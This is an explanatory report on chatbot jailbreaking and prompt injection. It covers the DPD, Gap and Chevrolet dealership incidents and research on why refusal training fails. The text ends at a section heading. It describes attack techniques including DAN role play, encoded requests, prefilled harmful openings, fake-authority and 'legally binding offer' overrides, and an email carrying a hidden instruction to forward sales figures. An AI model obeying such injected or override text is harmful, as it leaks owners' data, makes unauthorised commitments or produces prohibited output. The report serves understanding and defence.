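# Jailbreaking chatbots: how safeguards are circumvented, what harm results, and what makes it harder

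## What is a chatbot jailbreak, and why can safeguards be circumvented?

A chatbot jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, with which a user gets a language model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The output may be dangerous, such as help with a weapon, or merely unsuitable for its setting, such as swearing from a customer-service assistant. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can attempt a jailbreak, and people have done so since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

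One of the best-known cases involved the delivery company DPD. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a parcel and could not get DPD's chatbot to put him through to a human. He asked it instead for a joke, and then for a poem about its own failings, which it wrote. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot said it was not allowed to swear, but swore anyway when Beauchamp asked. DPD switched off the AI part of the service and blamed an error after a system update.

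The bot had a role and at least one explicit rule, and a few ordinary requests made it drop both. That is a jailbreak in the everyday sense, although DPD's explanation leaves some doubt about how much of a safeguard was working that day. The same doubt applies to a newer case. In December 2025 a chatbot on the website of the clothing company Gap answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The Information reported that Sierra, the startup whose software ran the bot, had apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said this person had tried to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' bots, and that its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where someone had misconfigured the guardrails. Chai, in *The Gap incident*, a blog post for another software vendor,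 gives a less dramatic account in which users asked off-topic questions and the bot answered them. If Chai is right, there was little to circumvent, and users didn't need the cunning that the word "jailbreak" suggests.

Researchers use a narrower definition. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from a harmful prompt *P* that a model *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* to get a new prompt *P′ = T(P)*, and the model returns a reply *R = M(P′)*. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the reply with the original prompt because the transformed one may look nothing like it. DPD's poem hardly counts under this definition, since the request was harmless. The everyday sense is therefore more useful for a company with a brand to protect.

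In jailbreak tests, success usually means only that the model answered. In *Jailbroken*, an early study whose terms the field still uses, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) counted any on-topic answer to a prohibited request as a success. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, though they noted that many looked informative.

### How a model writes, and where the safeguards sit

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y₁*, *y₂*, *y₃* and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

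p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on those before it, so a reply tends to continue the way it began. The formula for each token's probability has no term for rules. A chatbot refuses because its training, or the preceding text, has made a refusal the likely continuation. Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the chatbot can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

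Refusal training is the developer's main way of making refusals likely. A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing. The result, called a base model, will continue a harmful passage about as readily as a recipe. The developer then trains it further on examples of good replies written by people, and on a reward signal derived from people's preferences between replies. Some of these examples and preferences involve requests the model should decline. This further training adjusts probabilities across the whole model rather than installing a list of forbidden topics.

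A second layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's messages that might name the company, the permitted subjects and the tone. It is quick and easy to change. However, the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's messages, with special markers showing the source of each part, and models do not follow those markers very reliably. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, summarised work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its marker. In their tests, attack text written in the style of a more trusted source worked 61% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time when they reworded it to remove that style and keep the meaning.

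Classifiers are separate, usually smaller systems that can check the user's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. A persuasive prompt that works on the model may not work on the classifier. However, Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards will miss material that only the model can decode.

The last layer is account monitoring, which looks for misuse by a person, while the other layers check individual messages or replies. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, uses shoplifting as an example. A model that declines to teach shoplifting may still advise a shopkeeper on deterring thieves, and a thief could learn from that advice. OpenAI treated this as misuse by the human rather than a fault in the reply, and said it might lead to action against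 the user's account.

Both the developer and the deployer set the rules that these layers enforce. The developer trains the model and decides what it should never do for anyone. The deployer offers it to the public in a product, often under its own brand, and decides what suits that product. At Gap, a third party, Sierra, stood between the model and the retailer. The terms can be confusing because OpenAI calls the businesses that build on its models "developers", while Anthropic, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), calls them "operators".

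*Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when instructions conflict. A small set of hard rules applies to businesses and users alike, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb whoever makes it. Most of the other rules are defaults, which can be overridden. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 but kept the order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy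 and in practice.

DPD's ban on swearing was a deployer's rule. Few people would object if a general-purpose assistant swore at an adult user's request. The distinction between deployers' and developers' rules matters when judging how serious a jailbreak is, because a developer can train its prohibitions into the model and back them with classifiers, while a deployer's rules often depend on a system prompt and whatever filters the vendor supplies. Getting a shop's chatbot to discuss Nazi Germany is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model would help anyone build a weapon.

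### From phones to ChatGPT

The term "jailbreak" came from phones. Soon after Apple released the iPhone in 2007, owners began to "jailbreak" it by removing Apple's restrictions so that they could install software the company had not approved. A phone stays jailbroken, but a jailbreak prompt does not change the chatbot's model, so the next conversation starts with the safeguards back in place.

ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, and within weeks users were trading prompts on social media that got it to ignore its restrictions. Many relied on role play. In the most famous, "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), users asked the model to play a character exempt from the rules. By the spring of 2023, a website called Jailbreak Chat was collecting such prompts and letting visitors vote on them. Wei and colleagues used four of the most popular in their tests.

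### Why trained refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why these prompts worked even on models that developers had spent months hardening.

They called the first "competing objectives". A developer trains a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a request so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unnatural text. Safety training then has to outweigh everything else the model has learned, and sometimes it doesn't. To test this, the researchers altered two simple attacks of this kind to remove the conflict. On GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. Both results fit this explanation, though the test used only 32 requests.

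The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers much less material than training in text prediction, which includes rare languages, computer encodings and odd formats. The model can therefore understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. A more capable model can be more vulnerable as a result. When the researchers put their requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 34% of them. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

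When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective combinations of simple techniques raised these rates to 94% and 84%, respectively. An attacker who could choose from 28 methods for each request succeeded on all 32 with both models, and on at least 96% of another 317 requests not used to design the attacks. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, since every role-play prompt failed on it. This training did not protect it against the other methods, and it also made the model refuse a harmless request phrased as role play.

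Wei and colleagues therefore argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. They acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly for closed models such as GPT-4.

A year later Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked inside two open models, Llama-2 and Gemma, and found something more specific. For each they had the base model and the safety-trained version, so they could compare the two token by token on harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions *p* and *q* over the next token *w* is

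D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Models with and without safety training differed widely in their predictions for the first few tokens of a reply and much less after that, so safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin one.

The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate dropped to 2.1%. They also started the safety-trained models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer. As they lengthened this opening, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

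Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this. People who write training examples don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal, because people don't normally talk that way. The reward stage doesn't help either, since it scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces the bad openings that would be penalized. The finding also makes Wei and colleagues' first cause more concrete. Once a harmful reply has begun, little counteracts the model's tendency to continue it.

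All these models are now old, and the percentages date from 2023 and 2024, but the explanations have held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the two causes, and tests the second by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly affects the start of a reply. A base model is already good at continuing whatever opening it has, so the training signal is weak at later positions in the reply. The first update therefore barely changes those positions, the signal there is still weak at the next update, and the pattern repeats. As recently as October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described the shallow safety training of current models as a known problem. This claim calls for some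 caution, because testing it requires comparing a model with its base model, and the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release theirs.

Shallowness now seems to result from particular training methods, which developers can change. Qi and colleagues had already made models more robust by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly a model suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Training in stages raised the average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded. *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment before it commits to a decision, which spreads the effect of training across that assessment. Some developers have also removed the most direct way to exploit shallowness. Anthropic used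 to let businesses write the opening of Claude's reply, but Willison notes that the company removed this feature from its 4.6 models.

Newer work has also examined what happens inside the network during a jailbreak. Researchers can often find a "direction" for a concept, meaning a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when the concept is present. One direction tracks whether a request is harmful, and a separate one tracks whether the model is about to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's classification of the request as harmful.

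*HARC* (2026) compared three known attacks in these terms. The DAN role play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Disguising requests as computer code suppressed both, leaving the model in an internal state similar to the one an innocent prompt produces. These two results fit the two causes from 2023 rather well, since something outweighs the safety training in the role play, while the disguised code never triggers it. The third attack, in which one model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, fits neither cause cleanly, because the harm signal went negative while the refusal signal was active. With DAN and the rewritten prompts, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, but by then it was too late to change course.

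*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar finding. The model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but it appears at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and hardly at all in the ordinary words of the reply. The information needed for a refusal is therefore often present in the model but not reflected in its output. This is more hopeful than the view of 2023, because a defence can read the signal and act on it. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure remain insufficiently understood.

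### The families of jailbreak

Xu and colleagues sort the published attacks into seven types by mechanism. Most of the attacks fall into five families when grouped by the weakness they exploit.

- False context or authority works because a model cannot check who is speaking or why, so a claimed purpose or an official-sounding instruction can change which reply seems appropriate.
- Persona attacks use the model's trained readiness to play a part, and the character's manner then displaces the assistant's.
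- Gradual escalation spreads a request over many turns and relies on the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far.
- Disguised wording exploits the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered.
- Automated search has a program or another model try variations in bulk, and it succeeds because a refusal is only ever probable.

Attackers combine attack techniques, and the combinations did best in Wei and colleagues' tests. Most of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey need only the access an ordinary customer has. Many still depend on human ingenuity and reuse the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect. The survey also found far fewer kinds of defence than of attack, partly because an attacker needs to find only one way past the safeguards.

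## How does jailbreaking differ from prompt injection?

News reports and product pages often treat "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as the same thing, and specialists still disagree about whether one is a kind of the other. The difference matters in practice because the two attacks usually have different victims, and a product that stops one may do little about the other.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. By March 2024, so many people were using it to mean jailbreaking that he published *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, though he admitted it might be too late to correct them.

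In that post, Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on a language model. The developer writes a trusted prompt, the application joins untrusted text to it, and the model follows something in the untrusted text as if it were an instruction. Jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison says an attack isn't prompt injection unless it involves this joining of trusted and untrusted text, which programmers call concatenation.

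A prompt injection doesn't have to break a safety rule or involve an attacker. In June 2024 a programmer was testing a chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of Willison's software projects and adding the most closely matching passages to the prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil who liked snacks. The search had found release notes containing an example prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the chatbot's model followed it. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection.

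### The analogy with SQL injection

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A shop's website might build the command "find the orders of customer ___" and fill the blank with whatever the visitor types. If an attacker types a name followed by another command, the database may run that command too, because it receives a single string with nothing to mark where the shop's part ends.

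A translation app built on a language model does much the same thing in English. It puts "translate the following" in front of the user's text and sends both to the model. If the user's text is an instruction to talk like a pirate, the model may follow it instead of translating it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but it can't be prevented in the same way. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model has no comparable separation and processes instructions as just more text. Developers can train a model to prioritise some passages, or mark others as data, but the underlying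 technology has no such distinction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

### Comparing the two

Prompt injection can be direct, where the user types the untrusted text, or indirect, where the text arrives in a document, web page or email that the application reads. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it. Indirect injection differs more clearly from a jailbreak than direct injection does.

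| | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | Often a third party who plants text where the application will read it; sometimes the user |
| Who is the victim | The developer or deployer, and anyone the user harms with the output | Often the user; sometimes the deployer |
| Which boundary fails | Between what the model can produce and what its safety rules allow | Between trusted instructions and untrusted text |
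| What is at stake | Prohibited or embarrassing output | Whatever the application can reach, such as private files or an email account |
| Which defence helps | Refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring | Limits on what the application can do after reading untrusted text |

If a user coaxes a general-purpose assistant into writing a racist insult that its training should have prevented, that is a jailbreak. The user is the attacker, no one else's text is involved, and the rule that failed was set by the model's developer.

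Suppose a digital assistant reads and answers a person's email, and a stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest sales figures. This is close to Willison's main example of prompt injection. Forwarding an email breaks no safety rule, and the assistant should do it if its owner asks. The request is wrong only because it came from a stranger. The victim is the assistant's owner, who may never see the instruction.

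A shop's chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose its system prompt tells it to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer gets it to write jokes about politicians. By Willison's test this is prompt injection, because the application joined the customer's text to the shop's prompt and the customer's text overrode that prompt. The model's own safety rules may not have been involved. But the case also resembles jailbreaking, because the customer is the attacker, the shop is the victim, and the damage is an unsuitable reply. Sierra used the word "jailbreak" for the attempts on its clients' bots, and most people would probably use it for DPD's swearing chatbot too.

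Willison acknowledges a lot of overlap between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in a system prompt, which an injection can override. The classification then depends on where the developer put the rule. If a company moved a ban on swearing from the system prompt into the model's training, the same request from the same customer would be a different kind of attack. The customer can't see where the rule is and has no reason to care, and the everyday sense of "jailbreak" covers the request either way.

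The last case involves an agent, a model that can use tools and carry out several steps by itself. While browsing for its user, the agent reads a web page where someone has planted text that gets it to drop a safety rule, perhaps one against writing malicious software. It seems reasonable to call this both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, since the first term describes how the attack arrived and the second describes what it did. Willison accepts that people can sometimes jailbreak a model through prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* adds that jailbreaking tactics can also enable an injection, but still treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct techniques.

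### The case for grouping them

Three widely used security references have grouped the two more closely than Willison does, though their current wording differs.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its 2025 list of the main risks to language-model applications described jailbreaking as the form in which the attacker makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely, according to a Real Python glossary entry. OWASP still said that the two need different defences. A new edition (OWASP, 2026) replaced that list on August 3, 2026, and kept the grouping. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, the new edition treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, distinguished by the attacker's goal.

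This follows from OWASP's definition of prompt injection as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The definition concerns the input's effect and does not require anyone to have joined trusted and untrusted text, so almost any successful jailbreak in an application fits it. OWASP also reasons that, because everything reaches the model in one stream, an attacker who wants a prohibited answer and an attacker who wants someone's files are exploiting the same lack of separation.

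ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers any means of getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour, including altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who downloads an open model and strips out its refusals has jailbroken it in this sense without injecting any text, so jailbreaking cannot simply be a kind of prompt injection. The categories still overlap, since the *LLM Prompt Injection* entry includes prompts meant to bypass a model's defences, and the *Direct* entry, on injection by a user, gives generating harmful content as an example of its purpose.

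The US standards agency NIST now defines prompt injection by concatenation, much as Willison does. In January 2024, Willison complained in a short note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an earlier edition of the agency's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The edition from NIST (2025) has a broader category, the "direct prompting attack", for any attack by the system's main user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompt injection is one in which the user's instructions follow more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. An attack can be both, as it probably is when the customer overrides a shop's system prompt.

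NIST's scheme is inconsistent about whether text planted in a web page for an agent to read counts as a jailbreak. Its glossary classifies every jailbreak as a direct attack, which only the main user can carry out. However, its chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques that a third party can use.

Grouping jailbreaking with prompt injection is most useful to people who test systems. NIST observes that many prompting techniques work for several different goals, and a tester will try much the same things whether the goal is to get a rude reply or to extract a customer database. The grouping is less useful to everyone else. Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 ranking, for the third time in a row according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Because that category includes jailbreaks,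 the ranking gives a retailer little help in deciding whether to worry more about customers jailbreaking its chatbot for fun or about instructions hidden in the emails its software reads.

Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in breaking AI systems, had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. When writing a paper about the competition, Schulhoff had found no agreed definitions and relied on what seemed to be the consensus. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), Schulhoff explains how a discussion on X with Willison and others changed that view. In the revised view, prompt injection overrides a developer's instructions with untrusted input, while jailbreaking gets past a model's safety mechanisms and involves no developer instructions.

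The revision makes the two easier to tell apart, but it may go too far. Most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, so a jailbreak with no developer instructions would be fairly unusual. Schulhoff's example of prompt injection also has features of both. A website asks users to describe their personality so that it can recommend a book, and a user instead tells the model to write a threat against the president. This overrides the website's instruction, but a well-trained model should refuse to write such a threat for anyone.

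### Role confusion, a possible shared cause

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides experimental evidence that some jailbreaks and some injections succeed for the same reason. Chat software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and the role determines how much authority the text should have. A web page arrives as tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. The researchers showed that writing style often outweighs these labels, then set out to measure the effect inside the model.

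Their instrument, which they call a role probe, is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at each token and estimates which role the model has assigned to it. For the user role, they define

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where *hₜ* is the internal activity at token *t*. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five role labels in turn. Since only the label varied, the probes could learn nothing except what a label does to the model's internal activity.

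The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If models relied on the labels, Userness should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% in the four open models they examined. A model can therefore represent a command on a web page as something its user wrote.

The probes also predicted which attacks would work before the model began responding. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where Userness was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. In a similar test on 626 chat jailbreaks, they measured how far the model mistook the attacker's text for text from a more trusted role. The success rate rose from 9% for the least convincing imitations to 90% for the most convincing. Plain requests for prohibited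 material had almost never worked on these models, and ordinary injections had failed against nearly all of them.

This is good evidence for a common mechanism, but it covers only part of jailbreaking. Ye and colleagues say that chat jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection and that they studied only jailbreaks that impersonate a role with more authority. They leave open whether other attacks work the same way, and some probably don't. A user who asks the model to play an outlaw, or who disguises a request in an obscure encoding, can succeed without the model mistaking who is speaking. The probes also cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are probably smaller than the leading commercial ones.

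If role confusion were completely cured, the hidden line in the email should fail, because the model would recognise it as part of a document. But when a request for something prohibited really came from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows, the model would still have to decide whether to refuse.

### Why a filter for one can miss the other

In 2024 Willison warned companies about products sold as prompt-injection detectors but trained on jailbreaks. Such a filter might block a request for a weapon recipe disguised as a bedtime story but let through the email asking for the sales figures. A request for a weapon recipe is suspicious whoever makes it, but the email asks only for things the assistant's owner might routinely request, so a filter that checks only the wording has little evidence that it is an attack.

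Training the filter on known injections helps to a limited extent. David C advises against relying on lists of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Ye and colleagues see another drawback in teaching models to recognise attack patterns. A model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also be less likely to comply when its user makes one.

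A filter made to catch prompt injections can miss jailbreaks. One way to catch an injection is to look for commands in places that should contain only information, such as a CV or a web page. This doesn't work in a chat window, where users are supposed to give commands. Willison notes that jailbreaking techniques can also defeat some injection filters directly, because many of these filters are themselves AI models.

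For prompt injection, David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than a party while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send anyone the sales figures, whatever the email said. The rule would not stop a customer from getting a shop's chatbot to swear, because that requires no privileges beyond being able to talk to it.

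## What inappropriate or out-of-context outputs do jailbroken chatbots produce?

Some outputs would be unacceptable from almost any chatbot, while others are wrong only because of where the chatbot is used. Sexual images of children are unacceptable everywhere. OpenAI removes them from its training data, reports confirmed cases to the authorities and trains its models not to produce them. A short computer program is an ordinary thing for a chatbot to write, but on a car dealer's website it is an off-context output, meaning one that doesn't suit the setting even if it would be harmless elsewhere.

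A lot of sexual and violent material falls between these extremes. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid erotica and extreme gore but make exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, according to a BBC report of June 2026 that MyJoyOnline republished. Developers also change their minds about what to allow. In May 2024 ChatGPT would refuse to write a steamy story about two people on a train, but Joanne Jang of OpenAI thought perhaps it should be able to, Michigan Public (2024) reported. OpenAI later planned a chatbot for explicit content, which would have written such a story without a jailbreak. It suspended the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after employees and investors raised social and reputational risks, according to a summary in OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026).

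Most of the outputs that embarrass or worry companies belong to one of eight types.

| Output | Where it is unsuitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Almost anywhere | Information on making explosives |
| Sexual or violent material | Some of it anywhere; the rest depends on audience and purpose | A picture of a bound and gagged woman |
| Abuse and slurs | Racist abuse almost anywhere; swearing only in some settings | A delivery company's bot swearing at a customer |
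| Political or religious opinion | Mainly where the bot seems to speak for a company | A bank's bot endorsing a candidate |
| Attacks on the deployer, or praise of a rival | Only in the deployer's own product | A Chevrolet dealer's bot recommending a Tesla |
| Unauthorised promises | Wherever a customer might take the bot's word as the company's | A new car for $1 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | Wherever the deployer wants its instructions kept private | A search engine's bot revealing its internal codename |
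| Unrelated tasks | Only in a product with a narrower purpose | A dealership's bot writing code |

In 2024, a hacker who goes by Amadon jailbroke ChatGPT into giving information about making explosives by presenting the conversation as a game in a fantasy world. When GZERO Media asked the chatbot about explosives, it replied that it was strictly prohibited from helping, which shows that Amadon had got around a safeguard.

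A leaked system prompt is unusual on this list because it may contain nothing offensive. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its codename, Sydney. How much a leak matters depends on what the deployer put in the prompt.

### An early attempt to define "inappropriate"

Before ChatGPT, one way to prevent inappropriate output was to have a chatbot avoid whole subjects. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a 2020 paper, these were politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sex and relationships. This approach is simple, but it also stops the chatbot from saying anything useful about them.

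Babakov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), from the Moscow technical university Skoltech and the phone company Mobile TeleSystems, distinguished inappropriate messages from toxic ones in *Detecting Inappropriate Messages on Sensitive Topics that Could Harm a Company's Reputation*. Existing filters looked for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and obscenities, but a polite message can also do harm. In Skoltech's *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021), Alexander Panchenko, the senior author, gave the example of a chatbot that has a courteous and helpful conversation about the best ways to commit suicide.

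The researchers defined an inappropriate message as one on a sensitive topic that could frustrate the reader and harm the speaker's reputation. With advice from the phone company's public relations and legal staff, they listed 18 such topics, including politics, religion, pornography, suicide and crime. A message on one of these topics could still be acceptable. *Beyond Plain Toxic*, a follow-up study by Babakov, Logacheva and Panchenko (2022), illustrates this with two messages about computer crime. Asking what to do after being hacked is fine, but asking how to crack an alarm system is not, at least if a company's chatbot is the one asking.

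The researchers relied on the judgment of ordinary Russian speakers to tell the two apart, rather than writing detailed rules. They took messages from a question-and-answer site and a discussion forum, and paid workers to pick out those on sensitive topics. A classifier trained on these messages then found more, which roughly doubled the collection. In the second stage, workers judged whether each message they read from this collection would harm the company's reputation. Logacheva explained that inappropriate messages are rare in ordinary text, so limiting the second stage to sensitive topics saved money.

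The 2021 study ended up with 82,063 labelled messages, and its classifier reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of messages flagged by the classifier that people had also judged inappropriate. Recall is the share of all inappropriate messages that the classifier flagged. A score of 1 would mean no mistakes of either kind. Skoltech's press release gave a higher figure, reporting that the classifier matched the workers' judgment in 89% of cases.

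The score probably overstates how well the classifier works, because the researchers had dropped the ambiguous messages, which a filter would find hardest. People didn't agree very well either. For a later version of the data, with 124,597 messages, Babakov, Logacheva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

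The study is now mainly of historical interest. The messages came from people on forums, and nobody was trying to trick a chatbot into writing them. The workers judged on behalf of companies in general, although a pharmacy and a toy shop would want different things from a bot. The definition covers only sensitive topics, so it leaves out a bot that writes code for a customer or gives away a car.

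Later tests also measure how well a model gets out of a difficult conversation. *Eye of Judgement*, a 2025 evaluation of Russian-speaking models, scores them from 0 to 2 on how safely they play a character. A model gets 0 if it falls for a provocation or brings up a sensitive topic itself, and 1 if it declines clumsily. To get 2, it has to give a convincing reason for avoiding the topic and steer the conversation in a sensible direction.

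### The $1 Chevrolet

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was browsing the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, and noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". White wanted to see how general the chatbot was. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that White asked for the least car-related thing that came to mind, a Python program, and the bot wrote it. According to VentureBeat, the program was meant to solve the equations of fluid flow.

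White's screenshots spread quickly, and other people came to see what else the bot would do. Chris Bakke, a software developer, told it to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Tahoe with a list price of $58,195, and the bot accepted. Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what deal to give. The Decoder reports that the bot responded by cutting the price of a used Chevrolet from $18,633 to $17,300 and adding a luxury weekend at a resort. Other users got it to recommend a Tesla, according to HotHardware's *Car Buyer Hilariously Tricks Chevy AI Bot Into Selling A Tahoe*.

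These users put in very different amounts of effort. White simply asked, which circumvented at most an instruction to talk about cars. Bakke overrode the bot's instructions with new ones, and Fraser claimed an authority that the bot couldn't check. Only Bakke's and Fraser's methods look much like jailbreaks, though the same news stories covered all three. Nobody got a car for a dollar, and Business Insider noted that the offer wasn't legally binding.

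Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot to several hundred dealers, noticed the unusual traffic and shut the bot down on that dealer's site. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath said that its software had "thwarted every attempt" to hack the chat over the weekend and that a new update would ban pranksters automatically. The screenshots seem to contradict the first claim, unless Fullpath meant only attempts to steal the dealership's data, which it said the bot never shared.

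The screenshots overstate how often the bot gave in, because people don't usually post failed attempts. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that people had been "at it for hours" and that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused silly requests and kept to the subject of cars.

### DPD's poem

DPD's bot wrote a poem for Ashley Beauchamp, a customer with a missing parcel, about a useless chatbot that could not track parcels or say when a driver would arrive. In the last verse, DPD shuts the bot down and everyone rejoices. The bot also swore and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

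Most of this was harmless as text, and a general-purpose assistant could write the same poem for anyone. The poem embarrassed DPD because the bot wrote it about the company on the company's own customer service page, for a customer with a real complaint.

DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and blamed an update for the chatbot's behaviour. The BBC's headline, *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, seems to follow that explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez found the chatbot apparently back online on the Monday, four days after Beauchamp's post, though Beauchamp was no closer to finding the parcel.

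### Graphic images from ChatGPT

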